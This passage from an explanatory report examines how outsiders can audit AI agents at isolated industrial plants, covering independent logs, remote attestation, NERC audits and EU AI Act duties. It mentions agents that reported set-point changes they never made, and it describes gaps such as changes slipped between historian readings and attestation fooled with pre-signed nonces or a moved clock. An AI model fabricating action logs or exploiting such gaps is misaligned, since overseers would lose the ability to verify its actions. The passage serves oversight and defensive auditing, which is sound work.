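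The solution is a second record that the agent and its software can't write to. At the pumping station, this could be the historian's record of the controller's set point, which an auditor would compare with the agent's log. A change that appears only in the historian suggests an unrecorded action, and one that appears only in the log suggests an invented action, like the set-point changes that agents at the Korean test plant reported but never made. Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. The log's hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

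The second record can also miss changes. If the historian reads the set point once a minute, the agent could raise it and lower it again within 40 seconds, between readings, and the record would show neither change. The controller should therefore report every change as it happens. If malware has taken over the controller, as Stuxnet did, both records may be false.

The station's claim that its agent made only approved changes is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One unapproved change is enough to disprove it, provided the approval log is complete for the period. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every change, and has to match each one to an approval. If the station lost an hour of approvals in a disk failure, Zhao would call the changes from that hour undecidable and report the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping. This seems fair to the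 staff, but an operator with something to hide may prefer losing a log to handing it over. Regulators therefore need a penalty for lost records high enough to deter this.

### Proving which model is running

A complete log can still name the wrong model. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a machine's hardware about which software it is running. A common form uses a security chip and works like this:

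1. The chip holds a signing key that never leaves it.
2. As the server starts, each program calculates the checksum of the next one before running it. The chip adds every checksum to a running code, much like the log's hash chain. The operator has to make sure that the model's weights are included.
3. The outsider who checks the server, known as the verifier, sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
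4. The chip signs the running code together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the running code with the one for the approved software.

*Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems commonly use nonces, values used only once, to show that an answer is new. Without a nonce, an intruder could record a correct answer, replace the model and keep sending the old answer. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes this attack.

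Over an outward one-way link, attestation fails at the third step, because the nonce can't get in. The plant can still send signed answers out, but the verifier can't tell whether the chip signed them today or last month. There are several substitutes:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted clock | When the chip signed the answer | Whether someone has tampered with the clock |
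| Nonces delivered in advance | That the chip signed after the delivery | Whether it signed all the answers on the first day |
| Nonce read out by phone | That the chip signed after the call | What happens between calls |
| Visit by an inspector | What the server is running that day | What it ran before and after |

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, lists signed timestamps as an alternative to nonces. Timestamps suit an outward link because, unlike nonces, they don't have to be sent in. According to the document, however, the clock is often outside the protected hardware. An intruder who can set the clock forward could collect answers dated for the next 90 days while the approved model is still running, then replace the model and send one answer a day.

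Nonces delivered in advance have a similar weakness. If a drive brings in 90 nonces, one for each day, an intruder on the server can have the chip sign all of them at once. The plant could keep them in sealed envelopes and open one each morning, but then the verifier has to trust whoever holds the envelopes.

The verifier can send a nonce, a number used only once, by phone. It generates perhaps 25 digits, a technician types them in, and the system sends a signed answer out over the one-way link. The technician can't forge the signature, so the verifier doesn't need to trust them. Each check takes a few minutes of staff time, so this may be practical once a week but not once a minute. Keylime, a program that checks connected servers, does so every two seconds by default, according to *ESAU* (2026). It would make almost 3.9 million checks between two site visits 90 days apart.

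A visit proves little if staff can restore the approved model the day before. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes devices that measure themselves on a schedule and store the timestamped results for later collection. Malware that was present only between visits could then appear in the stored results. The verifier can also request a new measurement on the spot, which is particularly useful just before and after a software update.

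A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the IETF document notes that the measurements may be much older. A server that last restarted 200 days ago may be reporting what it loaded then, in which case the report would not show any changes an intruder has since made to the model in memory. Operators can restart the server before an inspection or use software that repeats the measurements. Attestation also does not measure quality, so a model that has drifted badly would still pass as the approved model.

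### What developers never learn

Isolation also deprives a model's developers of evidence that would help them improve it. Site policies kept usage data from leaving the two gas plants that had GE Vernova's assistant, so Fu and Gabriel couldn't report whether it affected engineers' response times.

With the missing data, the developers could have answered basic questions. The assistant declines requests outside its eight operations, and a list of those requests would show the developers which operation to add next. They would also learn how often engineers repeat a question, which may mean the first answer didn't help. If the assistant regularly mistakes a speed signal for a temperature signal, as it seems to have done in the replayed trip, the engineers on site may have learned to ignore the mistake, and the developers wouldn't know to fix it.

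Misuse is even harder to see from outside. A provider that hosts a model can search for suspicious patterns across customers, but nobody outside an isolated plant would know that a contractor had repeatedly asked the model which signals keep a turbine's protection from tripping. Drift also stays hidden unless the plant retests the model and reports the results. CISA and its partners want vendors to tell customers when they discover that an AI can give improper advice, but a vendor whose customers are all isolated has few ways to discover this.

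Exporting everything from two plants would still not have settled whether the assistant saves time. Suppose engineers need three hours on average to find the cause of a trip, with a standard deviation of two hours, and the assistant saves one hour. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² = 63 trips with the assistant, and another 63 without it

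Short summaries from many plants are more useful here than complete logs from two. If each plant has four trips a year, two plants would take almost eight years to produce 63 trips, while thirty plants would take about six months. For each trip, a plant would have to report only how many hours the search took and whether anyone used the assistant.

Fu and Gabriel name local, privacy-preserving metrics as future work. A monthly sheet could list the number of refusals, overrides, failed retests and questions of each type, and someone at the plant could read all of it before it leaves. But the sheet would cover only what someone thought to measure beforehand, and the plant would calculate the figures itself.

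Outsiders can use sampled records to look for problems nobody expected. Suppose a plant logs 10,000 answers in a quarter and 20 of them are seriously wrong. A random sample of 200 has about a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a sample of 1,000 has about an 88% chance. The plant should also export every refusal and override, since these are rarer and more likely to matter. The outsider should choose the random sample only after receiving a checkpoint, so nobody can alter the chosen entries first.

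A resident inspector can read everything without any data leaving the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. They could carry out attestation in person, attend retests and talk to the operators who use the AI. Few are likely to be specialists in machine learning, though, and an inspector who works at one plant can't easily notice that the same model is failing at others. Most substations and pumping stations have no permanent staff, let alone a resident inspector.

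### NERC audits

NERC delegates most audits of the US grid to six regional bodies, such as Texas RE. Companies that operate the transmission system or balance supply and demand can expect an audit at least every three years. For others, including many that only own power plants, the regional body sets the schedule based on risk, so the interval may be longer. Between audits, the regional body can make spot checks or ask a company to certify its own compliance, and companies also report their own violations.

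The auditors normally announce a scheduled audit about three months ahead. They request documents, choose samples of equipment to examine, interview staff and often visit the site. None of this needs a live connection, so isolation hardly hinders the audit.

A NERC audit checks compliance with NERC's standards, and the cybersecurity standards don't require a company to record what an AI was asked or what it answered. The standards may cover the server that runs the model, in which case the auditors can ask about its passwords, patches and login records, but a company could still pass if the model had given bad advice for two years.

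Short log retention can also hinder an audit. Companies generally have to keep evidence of compliance for three years, but CIP-007 requires them to keep the security event logs of the systems it covers for only 90 days. By the time the auditors arrive, the logs they could have compared with the AI's own records may be gone. An operator who wants outsiders to be able to check the AI should keep both sets of records until the next audit.

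### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main requirements for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A different chapter of the Act requires post-market monitoring, but only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define those also start in December 2027.

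Many of the systems described so far are probably not safety components. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An AI that monitors gas pressure to prevent an explosion would likely count as one. A network detector that looks only for intruders would not, and an assistant that explains a trip afterwards probably would not either. The original Act also mostly does not apply to systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

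| Duty | What the Act asks for | At an isolated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system can record events automatically, and whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months | Works on site |
| Human oversight | People understand the system's limits, watch for overreliance, and can overrule or stop it | Works on site if the plant has trained staff |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Needs data that site policy may forbid exporting |
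| Incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Possible by phone, once someone suspects the AI |

The first two duties suit an isolated plant quite well. It may even keep its own logs better than a customer who relies on a provider's cloud. Zhao points out, however, that the logging article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. International and European standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

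Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty, but it depends on data from the plant, which isolation can block. Under the Act, the plant's operator may supply this data, but the plant doesn't have to open a connection. If the site's policy is as strict as at the two GE Vernova plants, the provider would have to rely on retests, visits and other customers' experience. A provider could make a monthly summary a condition of sale, and a regulator could accept that as sufficient, but neither has had to decide yet.

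The reporting period for an incident starts when the provider or operator becomes aware of it. If nobody at the plant connects a shutdown with the AI, the period may never start. Staff should therefore check the AI's log after an incident, even when a mechanical fault seems enough to explain it.

### Exported logs as a map for attackers

A strong argument against most of these exports is that every record that helps an auditor understand the plant may also help an attacker. CISA and its partners say that logic diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of operating sequences have lasting value for adversaries. The logs of GE Vernova's assistant would contain this kind of information, since each answer traces the conditions that can trip a turbine.

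Logged refusals are just as revealing. When the pumping station's software rejects 64 bar because the predicted peak of 71 bar exceeds the 70 bar limit, anyone who reads the log entry learns the limit and that a closing valve can push the pressure past it. Attestation has a similar drawback. The IETF document warns that knowing which devices run weak firmware helps attackers choose targets.

If a vendor stores logs from 200 plants in one place, an intruder who breaks in can get all of them at once, rather than the logs of a single plant. This danger is realistic because some industrial hacking groups already collect configuration and alarm files.

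Keeping every log inside the plant is not safe either. An intruder who reaches the server can read and delete the logs there, and outsiders would then lose the evidence they need to investigate the intrusion.

With a hash chain, a plant can prove that a log existed without disclosing its contents. The plant can export checkpoints (hash codes computed from the log) continuously and show the entries only to an on-site auditor, who checks them against the exported codes. Each entry should include a secret random number, since an attacker could otherwise guess a short record and test the guess against its code. In *aiAuthZ*, the codes cover a digest of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the operator can erase old content without breaking the chain.

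The plant can limit attestation data in a similar way. A verifier on site can check the detailed measurements and export only a signed result, such as "approved software". Outsiders then have to trust that verifier, so an inspector should examine it during visits.

Regulators already allow some secrecy. NERC auditors can access sensitive evidence through a secure store, which a company may run on its own systems. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure to be registered at national level, while most other high-risk systems go into a largely public EU database.

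None of this helps a developer who needs to read the engineers' actual questions to improve the assistant. The plant can let the developer's staff read them on site, or remove signal names and limits from a sample before exporting it. Both take work. An engineer also has to check the sample, because a question about an unusual fault may identify the equipment even with the names removed.
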